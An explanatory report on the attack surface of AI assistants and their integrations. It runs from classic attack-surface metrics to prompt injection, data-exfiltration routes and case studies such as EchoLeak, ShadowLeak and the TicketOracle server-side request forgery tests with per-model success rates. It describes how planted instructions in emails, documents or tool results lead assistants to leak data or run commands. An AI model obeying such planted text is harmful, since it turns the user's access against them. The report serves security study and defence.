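# The attack surface of deployed AI products and their integrations

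## What is an attack surface, and how was it measured before AI?

The attack surface of a computer system consists of the parts through which an attacker can send data in, get data out or cause damage. Examples include a web form, an open network port, an administrator's account and a configuration file that other programs can edit. Security engineers have used the phrase since the early 2000s, at first mostly for operating systems and servers, and much of their work is to shrink the surface by closing ports, deleting unused accounts and switching off features that few customers need. Vendors of AI products, by contrast, add to the surface with every connection to another system, and they compete on the number of connections because an assistant that reads a customer's mail, searches the company's files and books meetings is worth more than one that only chats.

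### The parts of a deployed AI product

An AI product is built around a model. In most current products this is a large language model, which takes in text, and often images and sound, and produces text. The model has no mailbox, disk or network connection of its own, so the application around it supplies them. Customers see part of the application, such as a chat window or a coding program. The hidden part stores the conversation, adds standing instructions from the company that built the product, and controls what text reaches the model and what happens to the output.

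A tool is a function that a model can call, such as one that sends an email or queries a database. The application gives the model a written description of each tool. To call one, the model outputs a short structured message with the tool's name and input values. The model only produces text, so the application runs the function and returns the result to the model as more text.

An integration is any link that lets the product read from or act on another system, such as a mail service, a calendar or a customer database. Vendors use various names for integrations, such as connectors, plugins and apps. Most need an access token, a credential that lets one program act on an account in another without the password. The user usually approves access once, on a consent screen, and the token works until it expires or somebody revokes it.

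An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of tool calls to complete a task. To arrange a meeting, it might search email for the other person's address, check two calendars and send an invitation, with each step depending on the result of the last. Because nobody writes that sequence beforehand, it is hard to list everything the product will do.

Developers used to write separate code for each pairing of an AI application with an outside service. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024, gives them a common format. An MCP server is a program that offers tools and data to AI applications through MCP. It can run on the user's computer or remotely. Anyone can write one, so a customer who adds one to an assistant may be adding a stranger's code.

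### Attack surface, vulnerability, exposure and risk

Suppose a firm gives its sales staff an assistant that connects to their mailboxes, with one tool that searches mail and another that sends it. The attack surface includes the chat window, both tools, the connection to the mail service and the access token. It also includes the mail itself, because the search tool passes the text of incoming messages to the model, and anyone can send the staff an email.

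Now suppose the developers meant the send tool to ask the employee for approval every time, but a programming mistake lets it skip the question when the recipient already appears in the thread. The mistake is a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can use. Once the developers fix it, the vulnerability is gone and the attack surface is exactly what it was: the assistant still reads outsiders' mail and still sends messages. It works the other way round too. If the firm connects the assistant to its file store, the surface grows even if the new code contains no mistake at all. A large attack surface may contain few vulnerabilities and a small one many. (Prompt injection, text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions, blurs the line somewhat, because it needs no programming mistake.)

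Exposure is how much opportunity for attack a deployment or a population of deployments offers, whether or not anyone attacks. This assistant creates a little exposure when ten salespeople use it, and far more when ten thousand firms use it and some give it a token that can also delete mail, even though the product is the same. Risk is the probability of a harmful event multiplied by how bad it would be. If the mailboxes hold only newsletters, the exposure may be high and the risk low.

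Published figures on AI security often mix exposure, flaws and attacks. A count of the servers that anyone on the internet can reach measures exposure. It does not directly measure how many of those servers have flaws or how many have been attacked.

### Counting attack opportunities in Windows

Michael Howard, a security specialist at Microsoft, introduced the phrase "attack surface" to software security in a magazine article in 2003. Howard, Pincus and Wing turned the idea into a metric in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*. They were dissatisfied with the two usual measures of security. Counting the bugs found in a program's code misses undiscovered bugs, and it treats all bugs alike when some are much easier to exploit or do much more damage. Counting how often a product appears in security advisories ignores how a particular machine is set up, such as whether its owner has installed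 the patch or whether the faulty feature is switched on. They proposed counting attack opportunities instead, meaning the features of a running system that attackers are more likely to use than other features.

A Microsoft bulletin from February 2002 illustrates the difference. The Windows component that displays web pages did not check the length of an object embedded in a page, so an attacker could use an object longer than 512 bytes to run a program on the victim's machine. Howard and colleagues described two attacks on this flaw. In the first, the victim visits the attacker's website. In the second, the victim opens or previews an email in Outlook Express, which used the same component to display messages. The flaw counts as one bug even though an attacker can exploit it in two ways.

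Howard had listed 17 kinds of attack opportunity in Windows. Pincus and Wing added three for scripting, for a total of 20, including open network sockets, services that run with full system rights, guest accounts, and files that everyone may change. Every instance adds a weight to the total. An open socket adds 1.0. A named pipe, another way for programs to communicate, adds 0.8 because pipes generally can't be reached over the internet. A service adds 0.4, plus 0.8 if it runs by default and another 0.9 if it runs as an administrator, so a default service with administrator rights adds 2.1, just over twice as much as an open socket. An ordinary user account adds 0.7 and an administrator's account 1.6.

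Windows NT 4.0 with Microsoft's web server, IIS, installed scored 598.3. After the team applied Microsoft's security checklist, which disables services, removes accounts and tightens permissions, the score fell to 395.4, about a third less. Windows 2000, which shipped with IIS switched on, fell from 342.2 to 305.1 with the checklist applied. Windows Server 2003 scored much lower by default than the earlier versions, and switching on IIS added little to its score.

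Howard and colleagues compared these numbers with what had happened to Windows users. The worms Code Red and Nimda had put NT 4.0 machines with IIS at far greater risk than those without it, and Code Red did not affect systems in the locked-down configuration. Many Windows 2000 users whom the worms hit, including one of the three researchers, did not know they were running a web server. The match is encouraging, but it is weak evidence because experts built the score from past attacks, so it should agree with them. Manadhata, Kaynar and Wing noted in *A Formal Model for A System's Attack Surface* (2007) that the list of opportunities and the weights both came from the history of attacks on Windows.

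The score's inventors warned against reading much into the total because it adds up things with different units, so a system with many open sockets and few weak accounts can score the same as one with few open sockets and many weak accounts. They preferred to compare two versions of the same system one class at a time. They called a comparison of Windows with Linux "a big mistake", since the two systems have different features and face different threats. They also noted that a fresh installation's low score lasts only as long as the owner leaves the optional features off. The default setting makes the whole population safer if 95% of owners leave them off forever, but it does very little if most switch them on. The same holds for an AI assistant whose connectors are off until a customer enables them.

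### A definition and a formula

Howard's method needed an expert who knew Windows and its history. In *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface*, Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007) wanted a method that was based on a program's design and could be applied to other software. They observed that most attacks involve sending data into a system or getting data out of it. To do this, an attacker connects over a channel (C), invokes part of the code (M) and passes or receives data (I), so they defined the attack surface as the triple ⟨M, C, I⟩.

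M is the set of entry points and exit points, which are methods (functions in the program's code). A method is a direct entry point if it receives data from outside the program, such as from a user, another system or a file. It is an indirect entry point if it gets such data from another method. For example, when a web server's login page passes a user's details to an authentication function, that function is an indirect entry point. Exit points send data out, either directly, as when a method writes to a log file, or through another method. C is the set of channels, such as network sockets, over which outsiders connect. I is the set of untrusted data items, which are stored data, such as files, cookies and database records, that the program reads or writes and that an attacker might also be able to reach.

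Simply counting the members of each set would treat them as equally dangerous, so each one gets a weight, its damage potential divided by the effort an attacker needs to use it. The attack surface score is then also a triple:

⟨ Σ damage/effort over M, Σ damage/effort over C, Σ damage/effort over I ⟩

A method's damage potential depends on its privilege, because an attacker who takes over a method gains whatever rights it runs with. A channel's damage potential depends on its protocol, and a data item's on its type. In all three cases, the effort an attacker needs depends on access rights. A method that only administrators can call takes more effort to attack than one that anybody can call, so it adds less to the measured attack surface.

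Manadhata and colleagues tried this on two mail servers, Cyrus and Courier. All the methods in Cyrus run under a special account called cyrus, which can open every user's mail. They gave this account a damage weight of 4, between 3 for an ordinary user's rights and 5 for full control of the machine (root). They then grouped the methods by who may call them.

| Who may call the methods | Entry and exit points | Damage weight | Effort weight | Contribution |
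|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, before login | 40 | 4 | 1 | 160.00 |
| Logged-in users | 35 | 4 | 3 | 46.67 |
| Administrators | 37 | 4 | 4 | 37.00 |
| Anonymous users | 35 | 4 | 1 | 140.00 |

The method score is 40×4/1 + 35×4/3 + 37×4/4 + 35×4/1 = 383.67, which the 2007 report lists as 383.60. About half of the 147 entry and exit points need no credentials, and those points make up 78% of the score.

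The channel and data scores are simpler to calculate. Cyrus opens three channels to the outside world, which count 1 each, and one local socket that only authenticated local users can reach, which counts 1/4, for a total of 3.25. Its data items are all files with a damage weight of 1, and a file counts twice, once for the right to read it and once for the right to change it. Of these entries, 50 require root access (effort weight 5), 26 require the cyrus account's rights (weight 4), and the remaining 50 are open to anyone (weight 1). Dividing damage by effort and adding the results gives 10 + 6.5 + 50 = 66.50.

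Cyrus scores 383.67 on methods, 3.25 on channels and 66.50 on data. Courier scores higher on methods and data (72.13) but lower on channels (2.25). The difference in channels is mainly due to an extra port that Cyrus opens so users can edit their mail filters. Manadhata and colleagues did not add the three scores together. Cyrus is the better choice for an administrator worried about intruders gaining higher privileges on the machine, because its method score is lower, but Courier is better for one worried about open ports.

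They identified entry points from the source code, counting a method as direct if it called one of a list of standard C input functions. They found the channels and files by watching the servers run. No tool available to them could trace all the indirect entry points, so they counted only some for the mail servers and none for the file servers they measured next, and they describe the scores as underestimates for that reason. The buyer of a commercial AI product would find these counts harder to make, because the vendor seldom publishes the source code and what an agent reads depends on its task.

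### What the score can and cannot establish

Manadhata and colleagues used this definition in the formal model to prove that if system A has every method, channel and data item of system B and at least one more, then, everything else being equal, A is open to all the potential attacks on B and some others. The proof is that A can do everything B can, and the additional method allows at least one sequence of actions that B cannot perform.

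In this theorem, a "potential attack" is any sequence of actions in which the system takes in or gives out data, even an ordinary, harmless request. The theorem therefore implies only that a developer who adds a function to a program, or a connector to an AI assistant, gives attackers more to try. How many attackers will try, and how often they will succeed, are empirical questions that a proof of this kind can't settle.

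The same paper connects the score to risk, which is usually calculated by multiplying each event's probability by its consequence and adding the results. Manadhata and colleagues treat the ratio of damage to effort as the consequence. The probability would be the chance that a given method contains an exploitable flaw, but nobody can estimate that well, so they set it to 1 for every method. This assumption is cautious and reasonable for a developer deciding what to cut, but it means the score doesn't depend on how well the code is written.

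They give a counterexample to their own metric. One system has 1,000 entry points with a ratio of 1 each, and another has a single entry point with a ratio of 999. The metric gives the first system the larger attack surface, although most people would call it more secure. They answer that the metric is for comparing similar systems, in which such extremes should not occur. That restriction matters a good deal for AI products, because one assistant may have fifty connectors that can only look things up, while another has a single tool that runs any command on the computer.

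The weights, such as "three times as damaging", are judgements, and Manadhata and colleagues acknowledge that their numbers are subjective. To see how much the results depended on the weights, they compared two Linux file-transfer servers, ProFTPD and Wu-FTPD, varying the size of the steps between privilege levels and between levels of access rights while keeping the order of the levels fixed. With a step of 2 between privilege levels and 17 between levels of access rights, ProFTPD scored 349.7 on methods and Wu-FTPD 444.6. Changing the steps to 17 and 6 reversed the ranking, with ProFTPD scoring 1785.3 and Wu-FTPD 1672.1.

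The reversal comes from the way the two programs use accounts. ProFTPD runs 39 of its entry and exit points under a special account of middle rank. Wu-FTPD has no such account and runs 69 of its entry and exit points at the lowest rank, which has a weight of 3 in both sets. The first set gives the middle rank a weight of 5, and Wu-FTPD has the larger attack surface because its counts are higher. The second set raises the middle rank's weight to 20, which makes ProFTPD's attack surface larger. Someone who thinks the special account is slightly more dangerous than an ordinary user's will therefore prefer ProFTPD, while someone who thinks it is far more dangerous will prefer Wu-FTPD.

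Based on this exercise, they recommend a medium step between privilege weights, which for the file servers meant a step of roughly 3 to 14. But their published comparison of the two servers used weights of 3, 4 and 5, a step of one. By their own analysis, when the step is that small, the number of entry and exit points determines the servers' ranking and access rights don't affect it.

The mail servers were less sensitive: Courier had the larger method score under almost any weights, because it has 229 entry and exit points to Cyrus's 147. The metric seems dependable where two products differ greatly in size and fragile where they are close, which is where a buyer would most want help. Researchers who devise scores for AI agents have to choose weights too. (Two of the method scores in the 2007 report also contain slips. Courier's appears as 522.00 and ProFTPD's as 312.99, where the tables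 of counts and weights give 473.67 and 322.00. Neither correction changes which server comes out ahead.)

### Did anyone check the score against attacks?

Manadhata and colleagues tested the assumptions behind the method in two ways, starting with an email survey of 20 experienced Linux administrators, fifteen of them at universities. Most agreed that methods (95%), channels (95%) and data (85%) are the right dimensions. Fewer (70%) agreed that the ratio of damage to effort indicates how likely attackers are to use a resource, and 20% disagreed. Only 45% accepted a channel's protocol as a sign of how much damage it can do, and the same share accepted a data item's type as one.

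The objectors made a good argument that the damage depends on the method that processes the data, so a file and a cookie are equally attractive to an attacker. The same reasoning applies fairly well to AI assistants, where an incoming email is as dangerous as the tools available to the assistant that reads it. Still, a survey of this kind measures only whether professionals find a measurement method plausible, and twenty people, mostly from universities, is a small sample.

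The second test used 110 security bulletins that Microsoft published between January 2004 and February 2006. Many covered several flaws or several versions of Windows, so they yielded 202 observations. All 202 necessarily involved a method, since each bulletin describes the code that contains the flaw. A channel was involved in 170 and a data item in 108. The researchers used a regression to test which attributes were associated with Microsoft's severity rating, which runs from low to critical. Flaws in methods with higher privilege tended to get higher ratings (a coefficient of 0.948), and flaws that required more access rights tended to get lower ones (−0.584 for methods, and about −0.31 for both channels and data). All these results were statistically significant.

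The regression results are also close to what one would expect, because Microsoft's ratings reflect how much harm a flaw can do and how hard it is to exploit. The regression confirms that privilege and access rights are decent stand-ins for damage and effort, but it doesn't measure how often anyone attacked the products. Manadhata and colleagues acknowledge that they validated the steps of the method and not the resulting scores, and they left the comparison with real attacks for future work.

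Instead, they had a few cases. The Sasser worm spread through a flaw in a Windows interface that anyone could reach over the network in Windows 2000 and Windows XP. Microsoft had restricted that interface to local administrators in Windows Server 2003 to reduce the attack surface, so Sasser did not affect it. The Zotob worm failed against XP and Server 2003 for a similar reason. These cases illustrate the mechanism well, because a change in access rights alone kept the worm out, but they were chosen after the event. A fair test would also include restrictions that made no difference and systems with large attack surfaces that nobody attacked.

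### Six meanings of one phrase

Researchers who later took up the idea did not all mean the same thing by it. In *Attack Surface Definitions*, Theisen, Munaiah and colleagues (2018) searched five databases of academic and technical writing, most recently in mid-2016, and sorted 644 works that used the phrase. Of these, 459 (71%) neither defined it nor cited a definition, 86 cited a definition, and 48 offered their own. The remaining 51 were irrelevant, and excluding them raises the share with no definition to 77%. The most frequently cited definition, with 43 citations, came from *An Attack Surface Metric* by Manadhata and Wing (2011).

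Two of the reviewers independently grouped the 19 definitions that other works had cited, then agreed on six themes. The themes differ in substance, as the earlier sales assistant example shows.

| Theme | What counts as attack surface | In the sales assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | The system's functions, channels and data | Both tools, the mail connection, the stored mail |
| Adversaries | Every way an attacker could cause damage | Only the routes for which a feasible attack exists |
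| Flows | The paths of data and control open to a user | Fewer paths for an employee who may only search |
| Features | An itemised list of features open to attack | The number of tools and integrations switched on |
| Barriers | The defences that prevent attacks | The approval step before sending |
| Reachable vulnerabilities | The flaws that outsiders can get at | The approval bug, until the developers fix it |

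Theisen and colleagues treat the definition by Howard, Pincus and Wing as the canonical one but do not insist on it. They recommend that writers choose whichever of the six definitions suits their field, cite it, and make clear whether they mean a program, a network or something else. This is sensible advice, but readers still have to check which definition a statistic uses. Fixing the approval bug in the sales assistant leaves its attack surface the same size under the first definition in the table, but reduces it to nothing under the last, provided the assistant has no other flaws. Two vendors may therefore both be right when one says a patch has reduced the attack surface and the other says a new connector has enlarged it, but their figures cannot be compared because they rest on different definitions.

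## Where can an attacker get into an AI product?

Suppose an online shop runs a customer support assistant. It reads two sources that outsiders can write to, the chat window on the shop's website and the support mailbox. It can send data out in two ways, by emailing and by fetching a web address, which it does to check parcels on couriers' tracking pages. It can also search customer records for names, addresses and past orders. None of these features is unusual.

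The shop's assistant passes each message it receives to a model, which may act on it. The mail servers that Manadhata and colleagues measured also receive messages from strangers, but they only store and forward them.

### Why a message can work as a command

When an email arrives, the application combines the shop's standing instructions, the tool descriptions and the email into one long text for the model. The model then predicts what should come next, and nothing in that process reliably separates the shop's instructions from the stranger's email, which the model should treat only as material to work on. If the email contains something that reads like an instruction, the model may follow it, and the application will run the resulting tool call.

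Older systems had the same problem. *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) compares it to the telephone network, which once carried voices and control signals on the same channel, so people could operate the switches by whistling into a phone. Signaling System 7, which became the standard in the 1980s, moved the commands to a separate channel. Databases have a comparable weakness, SQL injection, in which an attacker types part of a database command into a web form. Programmers prevent it with parameterised queries, which keep the visitor's text separate from the command so the database cannot run it.

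David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that a language model has no separate channels for data and instructions and only predicts the next piece of text. Developers can put marks around an outsider's text and tell the model to ignore any instructions between them. Microsoft (2025) uses this technique but considers it a probabilistic defence, which makes an attack less likely to work but can't rule one out. David C therefore suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that an outsider can trick into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf.

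In direct prompt injection, the attacker is a user who types hostile text into the product. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts the text into something the product will read while it works for someone else, such as a web page, shared document or email. David C's example is a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve it. Attackers can hide the text with white letters on a white background or with invisible characters, but Microsoft points out that a plain text file works too.

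The entry point often determines whose rights the attacker gets to use. Someone who attacks a personal assistant through their own chat window can usually reach only their own data, while someone who attacks it through an email to another person can use the recipient's account. The shop's assistant, however, serves every visitor through a single account that can read all the records, so a stranger in the chat window has as much to gain as one who sends an email.

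### Entry points

*SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026) sorts attacks on agents by the stage at which hostile content arrives. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) sorts attackers by what they can write to. Together with the ordinary software around the model, these lists suggest eight entry points.

| Entry point | Who can write to it | What an attacker could gain |
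|---|---|---|
| Chat text | Anyone who can open the chat | Records and actions within the assistant's reach, its standing instructions, or a large bill for the shop |
| Uploaded files | The user, and whoever wrote the file | Control of the assistant during that user's session |
| Retrieved documents | Anyone who can edit a source the application searches | False answers, or private data from later conversations |
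| Email | Anyone who knows the address | Use of the mailbox owner's access |
| Tool descriptions | The tool's developer, or someone who tampers with the tool | Influence over which tools the model calls, and with what values |
| Tool results | Whoever controls the page, review or service behind the tool | Control of the next steps in a task |
| Stored memory | The user, and any content that can trigger a save | Influence over later conversations |
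| Web and server layers | Anyone who can reach them over the network | The data or the machine itself, without going through the model |

Uploaded files are easy to misjudge because the person uploading them often didn't write them. A customer who sends the shop's assistant a PDF invoice from another company may unknowingly pass on an attack.

Retrieved documents reach the model through a search. The application converts the user's question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds stored passages with similar numbers and adds them to the text the model reads. An attacker who can edit one of the sources, such as a public wiki, can plant a passage for the search to retrieve when someone asks a related question. Dehghantanha adds that the search may ignore access rights, so an honest question can return a document the user isn't allowed to see.

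Tool results are dangerous because they arrive in the middle of a task. *SoK* describes a user who asks a coding assistant to find and set up a popular project. The assistant downloads one whose README contains an order to fetch and run a program. If nothing checks the resulting command, the assistant runs the attacker's program on the user's computer. Tool descriptions reach the model before the task starts. Customers rarely read them, and a developer can change them in an update.

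Many assistants save facts about a user and add them to later conversations, so an attacker who tampers with this memory can cause damage later. In another post, Microsoft imagines a finance chief who clicks a "Summarize with AI" button on a blog, which alters what an assistant will recommend. Weeks later, the finance chief asks the assistant to compare cloud suppliers and signs a contract worth millions with the one it recommends.

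The last row of the table covers everything that would be open to attack even without a model, such as login pages, servers and third-party code. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) describes how a fault in an open-source component once caused ChatGPT to leak active users' names, email addresses and payment details.

### Exit points

The shop's assistant can send data out through its email tool or by fetching a web address. A fetch request carries information, though the shop's owner would worry about the email tool instead because fetching looks like reading. If the model adds a customer's home address to the end of a web address, whoever runs that website can find it in the server's log.

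The chat window can also leak data. When an answer contains an image, the user's browser fetches it automatically, and an attacker who chose the image's address receives any data the model added to that address. A link works similarly, except that the user has to click it. Besides images, links and tool calls, Microsoft lists covert channels, in which the attacker watches for a side effect. For example, if the attacker can tell whether the assistant called a certain tool, each observation reveals one bit, and enough repetitions reveal a password.

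Blocking a route that data can leave by can make a product somewhat less convenient. Amazon stopped showing links in its assistant Q for Business after a researcher found that they could carry data out, according to *Trust No AI* (2024). Some routes are also hard to monitor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature that researchers reported in June 2025 and OpenAI fixed in early August. An email with hidden instructions could make the feature search a connected Gmail inbox and send what it found to an attacker's website. The research agent sent the request from the provider's side, so an employer monitoring its own computers and browsers might have seen nothing.

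An attacker can also do damage without taking any data, for example by making the shop's assistant email customers a link to a fake refund page. The message would pass the usual checks for forged senders because the shop did send it.

### Old web flaws, reached through the model

Web developers check what visitors type before it reaches a database or appears on a page. A model's output is easier to trust because it comes from inside the application, but a visitor may have determined what it contains. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, August 2026) traces eight classic web flaws that attackers can reach through model output. Five have documented cases, and the researchers constructed the other three by analogy.

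The documented cases cover the main places where model output goes. If an application lets a model write database queries, a visitor can ask in plain English for the whole table of users. If the output goes to a browser as web code, it can run there as a script. A researcher used this on DeepSeek's chat site to read the data that keeps a user logged in. If the output goes to a shell, the program that runs typed commands, an attacker can add an extra command to a legitimate one. The security firm Snyk found this flaw in an MCP server for Amazon's cloud. Outsiders usually can't contact such a server directly, but they can plant text in a code repository that the victim's coding assistant will read.

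In one case much like the imaginary shop, a company's public chatbot took an order number from the conversation and looked up the order without checking who was asking. The numbers consisted of a fixed prefix and six digits, so there were at most a million to try, and nothing limited the number of requests. The chatbot gave out other customers' email addresses and shipping details. The flaw was the missing ownership check, and a web form connected to the same lookup would have leaked the same data.

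Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tested one of their constructed flaws, server-side request forgery, on TicketOracle, a deliberately vulnerable ticket site they built. In this attack, an outsider gets a server to contact an address that only the server can reach. TicketOracle's assistant has one tool, which fetches any web address the model supplies. The assistant runs on the same machine as an interface that lets administrators list and delete users. The interface's only protection is that it refuses connections from other machines, so the assistant can access it.

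Tests in April 2026 included four direct attacks through the chat window: checking which internal services respond, reading user records, deleting an account, and triggering a change through an address that returns an empty reply. Each direct attack was tried ten times on each of seven models. In an indirect attack, a fake system notice was planted in a concert review, and an ordinary visitor then asked about the concert. This attack was tested with and without a list of permitted addresses in the model's instructions.

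| Model | Direct attacks that worked, no list (of 40) | Planted review, no list (of 10) | Planted review, with list (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40 | 6 | 10 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 13 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The application was the same in every row, so the range from 40 to 0 comes from differences between the models. The list of permitted addresses stopped every direct attack. It also stopped the planted review against GPT-oss, but it made the review more effective against Llama, probably because the fake notice announced an addition to the list, and a model that has been given a list is more likely to follow such a notice.

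The zeros show resistance only to fairly simple attempts, because Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian did not refine their attacks against the models that refused. They also ran each set of ten within a single conversation, where a model can see its earlier answers and tends to repeat them. Claude's refusals, for example, shrank from long explanations to almost single words. Ten out of ten is therefore weaker evidence than ten successes in separate conversations would be. To take the decision away from the model, they recommend that it supply only the name of an event and that ordinary code build the address.

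In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (May 2026), Ma, Rong and colleagues studied how common it is for an attack on AI software to depend on the language model. They started from 230 open-source components listed on Huntr, a platform that pays people for finding flaws in AI software, and collected 2,888 vulnerability records for these components from three public databases. Five researchers labelled each record independently, then settled their disagreements. Only 116 records concerned language models. In 75 of those, an attacker could exploit the flaw without involving the model, for example by sending a malicious file path. The other 41 were "LLM-in-the-loop" vulnerabilities, in which the model is a necessary step of the attack.

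That is 1.4% of the records. The team excluded doubtful cases, so the true share may be somewhat higher, but an older collection had a similar share, with 11 such flaws out of 1,229. Most recorded flaws in AI software are ordinary software flaws. But the databases mainly cover code that people download and install, so a weakness in a vendor's hosted assistant may never get a record.

In 20 of the 41 cases, the application ran code or expressions that the model had written. Seven involved database queries, seven involved the model's choice of tools or of the values passed to them, four involved unsafe display of its output, and three involved code that interpreted the output. Vulnerability databases rated 51.2% of the 41 as critical, the top severity level. Ma and colleagues found lower shares in both of their comparison groups, but their paper gives inconsistent figures for the gaps. The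 abstract gives 15.5 percentage points for other flaws in language-model software and 30.3 for conventional flaws, while the body gives 28.8 and 35.1. Some of the gap probably comes from the types of flaw among the 41, since a flaw that lets outsiders run code tends to get a high rating in any software.

These flaws were also harder to repair automatically. Ma and colleagues tested five AI repair systems, each with four models. On average, the systems fixed 25.8% of these 41 flaws and 36.6% of the other 75. In LlamaIndex, a library that connects models to data, a database query written by the model could create files anywhere on the machine. One repair system blocked queries containing certain words, so it also rejected harmless queries that had "attach" in a name. The library's developers had instead configured the database to block the dangerous action itself, however the request was phrased.

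### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Microsoft's office programs. In January 2025 the security company Aim Security reported to Microsoft that an outsider could use Copilot to steal a company's data by sending one email. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is Aim Security's own account of the finding.

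The email never mentioned AI, and its instructions read as if they were meant for the employee who received it. It got past Microsoft's filter for prompt injection. The employee did not have to open the email, but Copilot had to find it when searching the mailbox to answer a later question, so the researchers who found the flaw made it long, with sections on many everyday office topics. "Zero-click" is accurate but makes the attack sound slightly easier than it was, because the employee still had to ask Copilot about something the email appeared to cover.

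Copilot could search the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats to answer questions. The instructions were for it to pick out the most sensitive information in its context and put that into the address of an image in its answer. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but it missed an alternative way of writing them. The web page also blocked images from unapproved sites, but the approved list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address it received. The browser requested the image through Teams, which sent the data to the attacker's server as part of the image's address.

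Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. It published an advisory on 11 June, the day Aim Security disclosed the flaw publicly. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Copilot now removes that type of link and embedded images from incoming outside content. Email is still an entry point, because an assistant that ignored mail from outsiders would be of little use to most offices.

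Microsoft rated the severity of EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. An assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA from three days after disclosure, reproduced by GCVE (2025), lists no exploitation, and Microsoft found no affected customers. The only people known to have carried out the attack are the researchers who reported it, so Reddy and Gujral overstate when they call it the first known case of someone weaponising prompt injection to steal data from a production system.

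*Trust No AI* describes a similar, earlier flaw in Copilot, which a researcher found in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July. There too an email made Copilot collect data from the inbox, but the employee had to click a link to release it. The programmer Simon Willison had seen similar attacks on about a dozen products. In a short commentary with the same title as Ravia's post, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Willison (2025) expects the same problem in any system that combines private data, text from attackers and a way to send data out, which includes the shop's assistant.

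## How does each integration widen what an attacker can reach?

An integration can give outsiders another place to send text, and it can let them reach more data or actions through the places they already have. Many connectors do both. If the online shop lets its support assistant read a public review site, anyone who posts a review can send text to the assistant. Connecting the assistant to an accounts database that only staff can edit doesn't give any new outsiders that ability, but an attacker using the chat window can now try to obtain invoices as well as home addresses.

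### Counting the paths through the assistant

The assistant takes in text from two outside sources, the chat window and the support mailbox, and has two outward tools, email and web fetching. Text from either source might trigger either tool, which makes four source-to-action pairs.

Suppose the shop adds a ticket system, where customers file complaints and the assistant posts replies. The assistant now has three sources and three actions, which make 3 × 3 = 9 pairs. In general, if a system has r sources and s actions, adding a connector that both reads and writes raises the number of pairs from rs to (r + 1)(s + 1), an increase of r + s + 1. The new source pairs with the s old actions, the new action pairs with the r old sources, and the new source and new action pair with each other.

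| What the shop connects to the original assistant | Sources | Actions | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Accounts database that only staff can edit, for reading | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Public review site, for reading | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Refund tool | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Ticket system, for reading and writing | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Ten systems like the ticket system | 12 | 12 | 144 |

Adding the accounts database leaves the count at 4, but a successful attack along any of those four paths could now take more data. Anyone comparing two products by their pairs therefore also needs to know what data an attacker could reach through them.

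The count assumes that everything the assistant reads enters one shared context, that nobody approves its actions, and that no rule keeps one source's text away from certain tools. If the shop handled chats and emails in separate sessions, and gave chat sessions only the fetch tool and email sessions only the email tool, the original four pairs would fall to two. A ticket system could undo that separation, because a chat session might write an attacker's instructions into a ticket that an email session later reads. The count also treats the couriers' tracking pages as trustworthy and leaves out the assistant's replies in the chat window, which go only to the person chatting.

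Under these assumptions, r × s is an upper bound on the pairs an attacker could try through the model. Some pairs may not produce a working attack, so increasing the bound from 4 to 9 doesn't make a break-in 2.25 times as likely. In the TicketOracle tests, two of the seven models refused every attempt even though the path was open.

How much risk each extra path adds depends on whether one successful attack is enough and how much the attempts tend to succeed or fail together. *Security Engineering of OpenClaw* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of agents in a self-hosted system rather than the number of integrations. With one agent, the probability of compromise was 0.24. With seven, in a set-up that carries out any action that any agent proposes, it was 0.86. That is close to the probability that at least one of seven independent attempts succeeds, which is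 1 − 0.76⁷, or about 0.85. Paths that all run through one model are probably less independent, because a model that ignores an instruction in an email will often ignore it in a ticket too.

### The confused deputy

An attacker who gets a message through can use the assistant's permissions. David C calls such an assistant an "inherently confusable deputy", adapting the term "confused deputy" from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*. Hardy's paper tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers.

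Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics on how people used it, and Tymshare's engineers let it write to any file in its own directory so that it could save those statistics. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A customer who had no right to change the billing file learned its name and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler did have permission to write to that file, so it overwrote the records.

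Hardy points out that the compiler's code for writing debugging output was correct when it was written, and became wrong when someone gave the compiler an extra permission for an unrelated purpose. The same thing happens when a company adds a connector to an assistant. Once the assistant can search customer records, the company's email tool can leak them, even though nobody has changed the tool's code.

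The engineers considered having the compiler check file names, but users sometimes had good reasons to write into other directories, and the list of sensitive files would keep growing. Hardy preferred to replace file names with a reference that identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. The compiler would hold one such reference for its statistics, and the customer would have to supply another for the debugging output. A customer with no right to write to the billing file could not supply such a reference to it.

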